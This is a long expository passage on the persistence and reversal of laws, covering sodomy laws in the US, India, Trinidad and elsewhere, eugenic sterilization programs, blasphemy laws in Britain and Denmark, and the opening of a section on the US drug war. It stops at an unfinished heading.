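American reform also started with experts. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, wrote a Model Penal Code for states to copy. In 1955 it decided that the code should not punish private sex between consenting adults. Illinois followed this advice in 1961, when it rewrote its whole criminal law, and decriminalization attracted little attention.

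Peterson (2021), in *The Walking Dead*, counts 21 more states that decriminalized sodomy by 1979. The number of states where it was a crime thus fell from 50 in 1960 to 28 in 1979, then to about half of the states in the mid-1980s and 14 in 2003 (13 by the Supreme Court's count). Many of the early repeals were part of new criminal codes, so legislators could vote to modernize the law without voting separately on homosexuality.

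Reforms that pass with little public attention are vulnerable to repeal once people notice them. Idaho's new criminal code, which omitted the sodomy law, took effect in January 1972. After an outcry, the legislature repealed the code within months and brought back the sodomy law. Arkansas dropped its ban in a new code that took effect in 1976, then made same-sex intercourse a crime again in 1977. Other states legalized sodomy only for heterosexual couples, as Texas did in 1973.

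### From *Bowers* to *Lawrence*

In 1982 a police officer arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom in Atlanta for having oral sex with another man. The Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) by five votes to four. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, framed the question as whether the Constitution gave homosexuals a right to engage in sodomy. He reasoned that a practice the states had banned for so long could hardly be a fundamental right.

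Lewis Powell first sided with Hardwick, then changed his mind and cast the deciding vote against him. While he was making up his mind, Powell told one of his law clerks that he had never known a homosexual. The clerk was gay but did not tell him. In 1990, after retiring, Powell said he had probably made a mistake.

The Court overruled *Bowers* seventeen years later in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Between the two rulings, according to Peterson, courts in eight states and legislatures in three ended their states' bans. Georgia's highest court struck down the law that *Bowers* had upheld. The Supreme Court also took a broader view of personal liberty in a 1992 abortion case, and in 1996 it struck down a Colorado measure that denied gay people protection from discrimination. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited these developments in *Lawrence*. He also cited the Wolfenden report and *Dudgeon*, which contradicted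 the claim in *Bowers* that Western civilization had always condemned homosexuality.

Six of the nine justices had also joined the Court since *Bowers*. Sandra Day O'Connor, the only member of the *Bowers* majority who voted against the Texas law, objected that it applied only to same-sex couples and would have kept *Bowers*.

### Opinion and personal contact

Both decisions roughly matched public opinion at the time. In 1977, Gallup found that 43 percent of Americans thought gay sex should be legal. That share had fallen to 32 percent by July 1986, during the AIDS epidemic. It reached 60 percent in May 2003, dropped to 48 percent in the weeks after *Lawrence*, and had risen to 79 percent by 2021. British opinion also hardened before it softened. The share of people who thought homosexual relations were always or mostly wrong rose from 62 percent in 1983 to 74 percent in 1987, so the Sexual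 Offences Act, passed twenty years earlier, evidently had not persuaded the public by itself.

One common explanation for the later shift is that more people came to know someone who was openly gay. Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of Americans knew a gay or lesbian person in 1993 and 87 percent did in 2013. People with gay friends are consistently more tolerant, but gay people are also more likely to come out to friends who already seem tolerant. The psychologists Gregory Herek and John Capitanio tried to separate the two effects in the early 1990s by interviewing the same people twice, about a year apart. They found that contact predicted warmer attitudes later and that warmer attitudes also predicted more contact.

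The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta used a national survey that followed the same Americans from 2006 to 2010, and found that those who knew a gay person in 2006 moved further toward supporting same-sex marriage than those who did not. Following the same people gives better evidence than a single poll, though the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed. An experiment would be better still, and in 2014 *Science* published one that seemed to show that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' minds for months. The journal retracted it the next year because of evidence that one of its authors had invented the data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose the problem, then ran a real experiment on prejudice against transgender people. Ten-minute conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months, but canvassers who were not transgender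 also succeeded, so the kind of conversation may matter more than who starts it.

The law affects how many such conversations take place. In 1954 a man who admitted to a homosexual relationship gave the police the evidence they most needed, and Wildeblood could speak freely partly because a court had already convicted him. From about 1970 a gay liberation movement encouraged people to come out publicly, which would have been far more dangerous before 1967. Decriminalization probably changed opinion indirectly, by making it safer for gay people to speak.

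### Laws that survived *Lawrence*

A law can stay on the books after a court strikes it down. Texas has never repealed the statute struck down in *Lawrence*, and about a dozen states kept sodomy laws into the 2020s. Peterson finds that some states still use them. Kennedy wrote in *Lawrence* that the case did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution, and some courts concluded that a general ban remains valid in those situations. Some states also made people convicted under such laws register as sex offenders. Sheriff's deputies in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, arrested about a dozen men between 2011 and 2013, some of whom had only agreed to go home with an undercover officer for sex. The district attorney refused to prosecute.

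If the Court overruled *Lawrence*, states that still have sodomy laws could try to enforce them without a new vote. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his *Dobbs* concurrence that the Court should reconsider *Lawrence*, but no other justice joined his opinion.

### Reversals undone in India and Trinidad

India's ban, Section 377 of the penal code, was enacted under British rule in 1860. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009 that it could not apply to consenting adults in private. The national government did not appeal, but private citizens and religious groups did, beginning with the astrologer Suresh Kumar Koushal. In 2013 two Supreme Court judges restored the ban and left any change to Parliament. They noted that courts had reported fewer than 200 prosecutions in 150 years, and took this as a sign that the law did little harm. The European judges in *Dudgeon* had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion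 from similar facts.

In 2015 the lower house of Parliament refused even to let a member introduce a repeal bill. But in 2017 nine Supreme Court judges recognized a constitutional right to privacy and criticized the 2013 decision, and in September 2018 five judges unanimously legalized private gay sex again. India's new penal code, in force since July 2024, has no equivalent of Section 377, so a future court would have no old ban to revive. The omission also means that no specific law covers the rape of adult men.

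Trinidad and Tobago went through a similar sequence. Jason Jones, who had left the country after homophobic violence, challenged its laws against gay sex in 2017 and won in the High Court in 2018. The Court of Appeal made gay sex a crime again in March 2025, relying on a "savings clause" that protects laws older than the constitution. The provisions Jones challenged dated from 1986, but the majority treated them as a new version of a 1925 law and reduced the penalties to the earlier level. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Appeal Court overturns ruling on buggery laws in landmark case* reports that Justice Bereaux, who voted to uphold the offenses, could find no prosecutions of consenting adults and called the offenses "largely an empty futility". The judges left repeal to Parliament, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Appeal Court reduces penalties for buggery* (2025).

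Jones appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which is still Trinidad's highest court. On November 10, 2026, it ruled unanimously in his favor, and its decision is final. Outright International's *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago’s Same-Sex Criminalization Laws* (2026) explains that the judges considered the 1986 provisions entirely new, so the savings clause did not protect them. If Parliament had left the 1925 law unchanged, the clause might well have protected it.

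This could limit the ruling's effect in Jamaica, whose ban dates from 1864. But Maurice Tomlinson, who is challenging that ban, told The Gleaner (*BUGGERY LAW SHOWDOWN*, 2026) that the decision was a wonderful development for his case. Jamaica's Supreme Court had ruled against a challenge in 2023, and a judge in St. Vincent and the Grenadines dismissed two challenges there in 2024, as Washington Blade (2025) reports. Grenada and Guyana also have bans.

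### New criminal laws

Some governments have recently created new offenses or increased the penalties for old ones. Uganda passed a law in 2023 that punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and some cases with death. The Constitutional Court had annulled an earlier version in 2014, after about six months, because too few legislators had been present for the vote. As after *Furman*, legislators could pass the law again by correcting the procedure. The court upheld most of the 2023 law in 2024.

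Iraq introduced prison terms of 10 to 15 years for same-sex relations in 2024. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, made homosexuality a crime for the first time, Mali in 2024 and Burkina Faso in 2025.

Russia legalized sex between men in 1993 and has not recriminalized it. But in November 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, without identifying any organization by that name. People who organize or speak publicly as part of the supposed movement now risk prison. Prosecutors have since brought cases against the staff of gay bars, and courts have punished people for displaying rainbow symbols.

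## Laws that outlast their justification: eugenic sterilization and blasphemy

Laws on eugenic sterilization and blasphemy lasted for decades after most experts and officials had stopped believing the original arguments for them. Blasphemy laws mostly went unused in those decades, but doctors continued to sterilize people. Sodomy laws, by contrast, still had many sincere defenders when parliaments and courts ended them.

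### What the sterilization laws claimed

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human populations through selective breeding. His followers believed that people inherited mental disability, epilepsy, criminality and poverty, and that families with these traits were having too many children. They expected sterilization to make the traits rarer in each generation and to save money, because institutions could release sterilized patients.

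Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907. It covered "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" in state institutions. Other states followed, but courts struck down several early laws, often because inmates had no chance to object. In 1922, Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research center in New York, published a model law meant to survive such challenges. Virginia passed a version in 1924 and looked for a test case.

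Officials chose Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster family had sent her to a state institution near Lynchburg after she became pregnant. Her mother was already an inmate there, and a social worker testified that Buck's baby daughter had a look that was "not quite normal". In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination.

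Little of this was true. The legal historian Paul Lombardo showed in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008) that Buck had become pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her lawyer, a former board member of the institution, called no witnesses. Her daughter made the school honor roll before dying of an illness at eight.

### Three dates

A law like Virginia's can end in stages. Experts may reject the reasons for it, officials may stop using it, and legislators may repeal it, all in different decades.

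| Place | Adopted | People sterilized | Experts reject the science | Last operations | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 | More than 60,000 | 1936 | About 1981 | State by state, mostly after 1970 |
| Alberta | 1928 | About 2,800 | 1930s abroad, 1969 locally | 1972 | 1972 |
| Sweden | 1934 | About 63,000 | 1930s | 1975 | 1975 |
| Japan | 1948 | About 25,000 | Before adoption | 1992 | 1996 |

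The Swedish total includes many women who asked for the operation. Historians disagree about how many of the others were coerced, since officials could require a signature before allowing an abortion or release from an institution. In Japan, about 16,500 of the operations took place without consent.

The dates for the loss of scientific support are the least exact, because experts changed their minds gradually. An early mathematical objection was that sterilization would reduce recessive conditions only slowly. Suppose a condition occurs only in people with two copies of a single recessive gene, whose frequency is *q*. If nobody with the condition has children, the gene's frequency after *n* generations is *q* / (1 + *nq*). For a condition that affects 1 person in 100, *q* is 0.1. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, or more than five centuries, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000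 would take 90 generations. The decline is slow because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom the laws did not cover.

The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied that the decline would be faster because people with mental disabilities often had children with each other, and he continued to favor sterilization. A more basic problem was that no such gene existed for most of the people concerned. Doctors had diagnosed many of them as "feebleminded" because they were poor, badly schooled or sexually active outside marriage. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association reviewed the research and found no sound scientific basis for compulsory sterilization. The Eugenics Record Office closed three years later.

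Nazi Germany had meanwhile sterilized several hundred thousand people under a law that borrowed from Laughlin's. After the war, supporters of sterilization in other countries avoided the word "eugenics", but many of their programs continued, and some grew.

### Why the operations continued

North Carolina performed about three quarters of its roughly 7,600 sterilizations after 1945. Its social workers could propose sterilizing people who lived at home, and by the 1960s many of those they chose were Black women whose families received welfare. By then officials talked less about genes than about whether a woman could raise children and who would pay for them. The laws had included these grounds from the beginning, so when the eugenic science was discredited, administrators could rely on them without new legislation.

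Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, when the case for eugenics was already weak in other countries. Food was short after the war, and many Japanese leaders thought the country had too many people. The law aimed to prevent the birth of "inferior" descendants, and it also made abortion legal on some grounds. A 1953 government notice told doctors that they could restrain, anesthetize or deceive patients who resisted. The abortion provisions later protected the law, because feminists who wanted to keep abortion legal had reason to fear any attempt to revise it.

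The people who were sterilized had the strongest reasons to object, but they could seldom do so. Many were children or lived in institutions whose directors had requested the operation. Some never knew what had happened to them. In 1959 staff at an Alberta institution told 14-year-old Leilani Muir that she was having her appendix out, and sterilized her. She learned the truth as an adult, when she was trying to have a baby. People who did know were often too ashamed to speak about it, and a diagnosis of mental disability made others less likely to believe them.

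Freitas-Groff found that referendum results persist most when an issue draws little attention, and sterilization boards drew almost none. They met in private and decided one case at a time, so nearly everyone else could ignore the subject. Alberta's board approved nearly every case it considered, and its members, who included university professors, had no reason to announce that the science behind its work was out of date.

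### What ended the programs

In Alberta, a change of government was enough to end the sterilization law. The Progressive Conservatives won power in 1971 after 36 years of Social Credit rule and repealed the law the following year. David King, who sponsored the repeal, said the law violated human rights. Geneticists at the province's main university had published a critique of it in 1969, so the scientific objection was already available to anyone who wanted to repeal it.

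In the United States, civil rights lawyers and a growing movement of disabled people made sterilization a public issue in the 1970s. The best-known case began in 1973, when a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and had marked an X on a form that she thought was for contraceptive injections. The girls' lawsuit led to federal rules on consent. The clinic had not acted under a eugenics law, but the scandal made officials nervous about every kind of involuntary sterilization. Many states then dropped their sterilization statutes while rewriting their mental health codes. Indiana and Virginia repealed theirs in 1974 and California in 1979. North Carolina's program stopped in the 1970s, but the state did not repeal the last of its law until 2003.

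Disabled activists were also important in Japan. One of them, Yuho Asaka, described the law at a United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, which embarrassed the government. In 1996 the Diet, Japan's parliament, deleted the eugenic clauses with almost no debate and renamed the statute the Maternal Protection Law, but kept abortion legal.

Sweden ended its sterilization program in 1975, when a new law made sterilization a matter of individual choice. Few Swedes discussed the program afterward. The historians Gunnar Broberg and Mattias Tydén published the main facts in a 1991 book, which drew little public reaction. In August 1997 the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about the program in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, and within weeks the government promised an inquiry.

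Even then, Sweden had not fully given up compulsory sterilization. A 1972 law required people to be infertile before they could change their legal gender, and that requirement ended only in 2013, after a court ruled against it.

### Why *Buck* still stands

No American state now runs a eugenics board, but the Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. It came closest in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), when it struck down a law that allowed the sterilization of repeat offenders. The law covered people who stole chickens but exempted embezzlers, which the justices ruled was unequal treatment. They described having children as a basic right, but did not reconsider *Buck* because the case did not require it.

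The Court can overrule a precedent only when somebody brings it a suitable case, and repeal made such cases rare because states no longer had sterilization laws to defend. Lawyers for people who were sterilized also prefer to win on narrower grounds, such as a missing consent form, than to ask judges to discard a precedent. In 1980, former inmates of the institution that had held Carrie Buck sued Virginia. A federal judge rejected their main constitutional claim because of *Buck*, and they settled for the state's help in finding and counseling others who had been sterilized.

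The decision still has some legal force. In 2001 a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman with a mild disability whom a social worker had pressured into sterilization. The court ruled for her because she had received no hearing, but it cited *Buck* for the principle that compulsory sterilization is sometimes lawful.

### Apologies and payments

Muir sued Alberta and won about C$740,000 in 1996, and hundreds of others then filed claims. In 1998 the provincial government proposed to limit their compensation under a clause that lets Canadian legislatures override some constitutional rights. It withdrew the bill within a day or so because of public anger, and later settled. Sweden paid roughly 1,600 people 175,000 kronor each, then worth about $21,000.

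Virginia's governor apologized in 2002, and North Carolina's did so later that year after a newspaper series drew on the eugenics board's sealed records. In 2013, North Carolina set aside $10 million to compensate victims. Only about 220 people qualified, and each received around $45,000. Most of the victims had died, and the state refused some survivors because a county office had arranged their operations without going through the state board.

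Japan resisted the longest. Its governments argued that the operations had been lawful at the time and that a 20-year limit on claims had run out anyway. A woman from Miyagi prefecture sued in January 2018, and others followed. The next year the Diet offered each victim 3.2 million yen, but only about 1,100 people had received it by mid-2024.

On July 3, 2024, Japan's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional from the start. It also refused to apply the 20-year limit on claims, saying it would be grossly unfair for the state to escape responsibility that way. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologized to victims in person two weeks later. In October the Diet passed a new law that pays 15 million yen (about $100,000) to each person sterilized and 5 million to a spouse, with a smaller sum for people who had abortions under the eugenic clauses.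 Applications opened in January 2025 and close in January 2030. Recipients are hard to find because many records are gone and most prefectures have been reluctant to write to people whose families may not know about the operation.

The payments recognized a wrong, but they came too late for most of the victims and could not restore anyone's ability to have children.

### Sterilization laws that remain

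Many American states still allow the sterilization of a disabled person who has not agreed to it. The National Women's Law Center counted 31 such states, plus the District of Columbia, in 2022. Iowa and Nevada passed their laws as recently as 2019. Usually a guardian applies and a judge decides whether the operation is in the person's interest. Defenders of these laws point out that some disabled people want to be sterilized but cannot legally consent, and that a hearing protects them better than an informal arrangement between parents and a doctor. Critics answer that judges tend to accept what the guardian says.

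The old argument that sterilization saves public money has also survived. In 2013, more than thirty years after California repealed its eugenics law, the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed that doctors had sterilized well over a hundred women in the state's prisons without the required approvals. One doctor defended the expense by comparing it with the welfare payments for children the women would otherwise have had.

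### A blasphemy law revives

Blasphemy laws did far less damage in their last decades, because prosecutors rarely used them. English courts had developed the offense from the seventeenth century to punish attacks on Christianity. John William Gott was the last person to go to prison for it, receiving nine months in 1921 for pamphlets that mocked Jesus. In 1949 the judge Alfred Denning said that insulting Christianity no longer endangered society and that the offense was a dead letter.

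In 1976 *Gay News* printed a poem by James Kirkup in which a Roman centurion describes having sex with the body of Christ. English law let private citizens start prosecutions without the government, and Mary Whitehouse, who campaigned against indecency in the media, obtained a judge's permission to do so. In July 1977 a jury convicted the newspaper and its editor, Denis Lemon, by ten votes to two. The judge fined both and gave Lemon a suspended prison sentence, which an appeal court later removed.

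The case left the law harsher than before. Lemon argued that he had not meant to blaspheme, but in 1979 the House of Lords ruled by three to two that this did not matter as long as he had meant to publish. Nobody had needed to settle the point while the law went unused. An unused law may be more dangerous than it looks, because courts have had no recent occasion to limit it and citizens have stopped planning around it.

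### Four repeals

The *Gay News* case did not lead quickly to repeal. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolition in 1985, but ministers did nothing. After the publication of Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*, some British Muslims tried to prosecute him, but a court ruled in 1990 that the offense protected only Christianity. The law could be made fair either by abolishing it or by extending it to other faiths, so people with opposite aims had reason to dislike it. Another failed private prosecution, over the musical *Jerry Springer: The Opera*, brought the offense back into the news in 2007. Parliament abolished it in England and Wales in 2008 by amending a large criminal justice bill, and the Church of England did not fight the change.

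Denmark's repeal also followed an attempt to revive the law. In February 2017 prosecutors charged a man who had burned a Qur'an in his garden and posted the video on Facebook. It was the first blasphemy case since 1971, when a court acquitted two broadcasters. Parliament abolished the clause in June, shortly before the trial, and the prosecutors dropped the charge.

Ireland needed a referendum to abolish the offense of blasphemy because its 1937 constitution required the state to punish it. In 1999 the Supreme Court said it could not tell what the offense consisted of, which left the requirement without effect. In 2009 the justice minister concluded that the constitution obliged the legislature to define the offense, and it passed a law with fines of up to €25,000. Police investigated a complaint about the comedian Stephen Fry in 2017 but reportedly dropped the case because they could not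 find enough people who were offended. In October 2018 about 65 percent of voters chose to remove the offense from the constitution.

Scotland had not prosecuted anyone for blasphemy since 1843. Its parliament abolished the offense in 2021, in an act that also created new crimes of stirring up hatred, including hatred on grounds of religion. The abolition took effect in April 2024. Neither this act nor the English one applied to Northern Ireland, where the old offense remained.

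England and Denmark repealed their blasphemy laws mainly because prosecutions drew public attention to them and gave legislators a reason to spend time on the issue. Scotland, where nobody had tried to use the law for generations, repealed it only when the government was already rewriting hate crime law.

### Denmark's law on holy texts

The Danish activist and lawyer Rasmus Paludan began burning Qur'ans at demonstrations in 2019, two years after the repeal. *Ignited by the Qur'an* (Kühle, 2024) describes how he filmed the burnings, put the videos online and later staged burnings in Sweden too. Riots followed one of his demonstrations in Copenhagen, and police repeatedly banned him from parts of the city.

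The burnings became a diplomatic problem in 2023. By late July, 15 countries had condemned Denmark, and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which represents Muslim-majority states, demanded that such acts become crimes. The Danish government defended its new law mostly on security grounds. Its announcement, Ritzau's *Majority in Danish Parliament adopts ban on Quran burnings* (2023), reports that police recorded 528 demonstrations with book or flag burnings between July 21 and November 28. The intelligence service believed the Qur'an burnings had increased an already high risk of terrorism. In October a gunman had attacked Swedish football fans in Brussels, and the Belgian authorities thought Qur'an burnings were part of his motive, though the war in Gaza had probably influenced him too.

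The first draft of the bill covered religious objects in general. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2023) objected that the ban on treating them in an "improper manner" was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. The government narrowed the bill to important religious texts, and parliament passed it by 94 votes to 77. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Vinding's *Ceci n'est pas un Coran* quotes the official notes that guide judges in applying the ban. Improper treatment includes burning, soiling, kicking, tearing or stabbing a text, in public or for a wider audience. The ban extends to objects that only look like a holy text, because a fake could cause the same trouble abroad. A work of art is exempt if the mistreatment is a minor part of it.

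Paludan and an associate, Dennis Corell Iversen, were the first people convicted under the law. In June 2024 they held a livestreamed debate titled "Shall we burn the Qur'an?" on the island of Bornholm. They had brought a grill and lighter fluid but did not burn the book. Iversen tore out pages and let the book fall into a puddle while Paludan encouraged him. In court they argued that the event was performance art, and that the book was an English translation, which Islamic tradition regards as an interpretation, not the Qur'an itself. The judges refused to hear experts on this. They ruled in May 2025 that the law requires only that a text have considerable religious significance, so a translation counts. B.T.'s *Rasmus Paludan kræves igen dømt for at overtræde koranlov* (2026) gives Paludan's penalty as 10,000 kroner, about €1,350.

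Paludan received permission to appeal because the case raises a question of principle, and the high court scheduled the hearing for December 3, 2026. Prosecutors have also charged him over five incidents in 2025 outside the Indonesian, Turkish and Pakistani embassies, and that trial is due in January. He says he burned neither a Qur'an nor anything that looked like one. Police have prepared charges against two other people.

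Critics have mostly objected to the reason for the law. The legal philosopher Jakob Holtermann called the law "the veto of the caliphate", arguing that a country that gives in once to pressure from abroad invites more. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, prime minister during the cartoon crisis of 2005, has said passing it meant kneeling to theological autocrats. The Danish Muslim Union supported the ban and also wanted more public education about free expression. The government promised to evaluate the law after three years.

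### The prosecution of Hamit Coskun

Britain has no equivalent law, but prosecutors have tried to reach a similar result with an ordinary public order offense. On February 13, 2025, Hamit Coskun, an atheist from Turkey who had sought asylum in Britain, burned a Qur'an outside the Turkish consulate in London and shouted insults against Islam. Moussa Kadri came out of a nearby building, threatened to kill him, fetched a knife and slashed at him. A passing delivery cyclist kicked Coskun as he lay in the road. Kadri received a suspended prison sentence.

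Prosecutors charged Coskun with religiously aggravated disorderly behavior likely to cause "harassment, alarm or distress". The law also covered insulting behavior until Parliament removed the word "insulting" in 2013. A magistrates' court convicted him, but the Crown Court reheard the case in October 2025 and acquitted him. Brussels Signal's *UK Quran burner wins landmark blasphemy case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the criminal law "is not a mechanism that seeks to avoid people being upset".

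The prosecution appealed, and the High Court dismissed the appeal on February 27, 2026. *DPP v Coskun* (Warby and Obi, 2026) sets out why the Crown Court had acquitted Coskun. He had protested alone, in daylight, for two or three minutes, outside a consulate, where people expect political protests. He had not aimed his words at anyone, and people walked past or stopped to watch. The prosecution thought the attack was the best evidence of the likely effect of his behavior, but the Crown Court replied that anger is different from distress, and that courts should be wary of letting one person's crime turn another person's speech into an offense.

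The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The High Court had to decide only whether the Crown Court could reasonably have reached its conclusion, and it stressed that everything depends on context. Someone who burned a Qur'an outside a mosque, or in front of a particular family, might well be convicted. In *High Court upholds acquittal for Quran burning* (2026), Humanists UK welcomes the outcome but warns that public order law still does not adequately protect people who cause religious offense. Evans (2026), in *Hamit Coskun*, calls the prosecution a "modern-day blasphemy case" that should never have reached court.

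The dispute continued in August 2026, when police arrested two people over an anti-Islam sign at a march led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, according to The Telegraph's *Protesters arrested for ‘f--- Islam’ sign in revival of blasphemy law row* (2026). Campaigners asked the police to drop the investigation.

### Blasphemy or public order

Governments defend such laws and prosecutions by saying that they protect people, not God. But public order was the official reason for blasphemy law from early on. In 1676 the English judge Matthew Hale justified punishing blasphemy by arguing that attacks on religion dissolve the obligations that hold society together, and Denning considered the offense dead because he thought this danger had passed. A new law justified by public order could therefore still be a blasphemy law.

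A more useful way to tell whether a country has a blasphemy law is by what a prosecutor has to prove. In Coskun's case in Britain, the prosecutor had to prove that his behavior was disorderly and likely to cause real distress to somebody nearby. Burning a flag or a novel could meet that test, and burning a Qur'an could fail it, as Coskun's did. A Danish prosecutor has to prove only that someone mistreated an important religious text in public. The Bornholm court did not need evidence that anyone had rioted or that any embassy had complained. By this standard, Denmark has brought back a form of blasphemy law and Britain has not, although British police and prosecutors sometimes act as if Britain had.

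Whatever parliament intended, both the Danish court and Paludan have treated the offense as a kind of blasphemy. When Paludan claimed a right to free expression, the court cited the European Court of Human Rights rather than security concerns. The European court has allowed states to punish blasphemous or needlessly offensive attacks on religious belief. Paludan now cites the same cases to argue that he should face a fine at most. The Danish government can answer that the same section of the penal code also punishes insults to foreign flags, which is not considered blasphemy, and that a state need not wait for an attack before acting.

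The two countries also differ in how they treat violent reactions. The Crown Court would not count Kadri's knife attack against the man he attacked. The Danish parliament changed the law largely because it feared attacks by others. The change may have made Danes safer, and protecting them is the government's job, but it also shows people who threaten violence that threats can work.

### What quiet repeal leaves open

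Repealing an unused law carries little political risk, because hardly anyone depends on it and its remaining supporters may not notice. Parliament could abolish the offence of blasphemy in England without deciding whether religious believers deserve protection from insult. The American states could delete their sterilization laws along with other outdated medical rules, without deciding whether the state may ever sterilize someone against their will. Officials therefore had no settled answer when someone later burned a religious book or a guardian petitioned to have a ward sterilized.

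Stating a principle does not always make a reversal last. Danish legislators stated their opposition to special protection for religions in the notes to an ordinary law, and a later majority was free to disagree. Irish voters removed the constitutional duty to punish blasphemy but did not forbid future legislatures from punishing it.

Japan's repeal in 1996 was as quiet as any of these, and for more than twenty years the government maintained that it had done nothing unlawful. The Supreme Court went much further in 2024, when it held that the constitution had never allowed such a law. A future Diet that wanted to bring back eugenic sterilization would have to overcome that judgment, which exists only because people by then mostly in their seventies and eighties went to court.

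## Why the war on drugs persists

The United States bans most recreational drugs other than alcohol and tobacco under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical value and risk of abuse. In June 1971 President Richard Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one", and his campaign against it became known as the war on drugs. Sterilization boards lasted partly because few people noticed them, but drug prohibition has lasted through half a century of controversy. Congress has not ended it, though it could do so by majority vote without amending the Constitution.

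### The record of regret

Official doubts about the war on drugs began early. In 1972 a commission whose members Nixon had mostly appointed recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of marijuana, but he rejected the idea. In 2011 the Global Commission on Drug Policy, a private panel that included former presidents of Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, declared that the global war on drugs had failed. A 2023 report from the UN human rights office called for a new approach that could include legal regulation, according to WOLA (2023), a group that campaigns on human rights in Latin America. The head of that office, Volker Türk, said in a speech that the war on drugs "has failed, completely and utterly" (UN Geneva, 2024). Other UN bodies disagree with him, including the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties and still opposes legalization.

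In a May 2021 poll of American voters, 83 percent said the war on drugs had failed, including more than 80 percent in each party. About two thirds wanted to end criminal penalties for possession and spend the money on treatment. The ACLU (2021) and another reform group commissioned the poll, and people who want harsher enforcement could also agree that the drug war had failed. Gallup asks a more neutral question, whether the country has made progress against illegal drugs. Semafor's *Americans more optimistic about anti-drug efforts, poll finds* (2025) reports that the share who saw progress rose from a record low of 24 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2025. Most of the change came from Republicans, while the Trump administration was firing missiles at suspected drug boats (The Washington Times, 2025). Many Americans who call the drug war a failure may therefore object mainly to how a particular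 government is fighting it.

Defenders of prohibition argue that it should be judged against what would happen without it. Bans make drugs expensive and inconvenient to buy, so fewer people use them. Alcohol is legal and kills more Americans than all illegal drugs combined. The opioid epidemic also began with prescription painkillers that licensed companies marketed aggressively, which suggests that a legal heroin industry could do similar harm. The case for ever-harsher enforcement is weaker. The number of Americans behind bars for drug offenses rose roughly tenfold between 1980 and the early 2000s, while street prices of cocaine and heroin fell by more than half. One can consistently believe that legal heroin would be a disaster and that most of those prison sentences achieved little.

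### Agencies, forfeiture and prisons

A common explanation for the drug war's survival is policy feedback, the tendency of a policy to create its own supporters. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began in 1973 with about 1,500 agents and a budget of less than $75 million. It now has more than 4,000 agents and spends over $3 billion a year. The DEA also helps decide how strictly to classify drugs, so it has a say in whether to relax the bans it enforces.

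Local police have a more direct stake. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property it links to a crime without convicting the owner. A 1984 law let local departments keep up to 80 percent of what they seized in joint cases with federal agents. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights forfeiture in court, counted at least $68.8 billion in state and federal forfeitures between 2000 and 2019, not all of them in drug cases. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found that police made more drug arrests where they could keep more of the proceeds. They also found that counties responded to the seizures by cutting police budgets, which made departments more dependent on the seized money.

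Prison jobs probably do less to sustain the drug war than its critics suggest. The California prison guards' union did spend at least $1 million in 2008 to help defeat a ballot measure that would have sent more drug offenders to treatment. But drug offenders make up only about one in eight state prisoners, so most state prisons would stay open without them. In federal prisons, they make up more than four in ten.

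### The UN drug conventions

Three UN treaties require nearly every country to keep some form of prohibition. The Single Convention of 1961 limits drugs such as cannabis, cocaine and heroin to medical and scientific use. A 1971 convention covers synthetic drugs such as LSD and amphetamines. A 1988 convention requires countries to criminalize possession for personal use, but only as far as their constitutional principles allow.

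A country can leave these treaties by giving notice, and Bolivia used this right to rejoin one on better terms. The Single Convention required countries to end the chewing of coca leaf, a very old custom in the Andes, by 1989. In 2009 Bolivia adopted a constitution that protected coca as part of its heritage, and it asked to have the ban removed from the treaty. The United States and more than a dozen other governments objected. Bolivia then withdrew from the convention, effective January 2012, and applied to rejoin with a reservation stating that it did not accept the rules on coca leaf. Objections from a third of the parties, or about 62 countries, would have blocked its return. Only 15 objected, and Bolivia rejoined in February 2013.

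Others have broken or reinterpreted the rules. Uruguay legalized cannabis in 2013 and argued that doing so served the treaties' purpose of protecting health. Canada followed in 2018 and admitted that it was violating them. Neither suffered much beyond criticism from the Narcotics Control Board, though Uruguayan banks closed the accounts of pharmacies that sold cannabis because American banks threatened to stop dealing with them. The treaties therefore do little to stop a government that is determined to legalize, though they give less determined governments a useful excuse not to. For smaller countries, American pressure has probably been the bigger obstacle.

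### Who is harmed and who takes the blame

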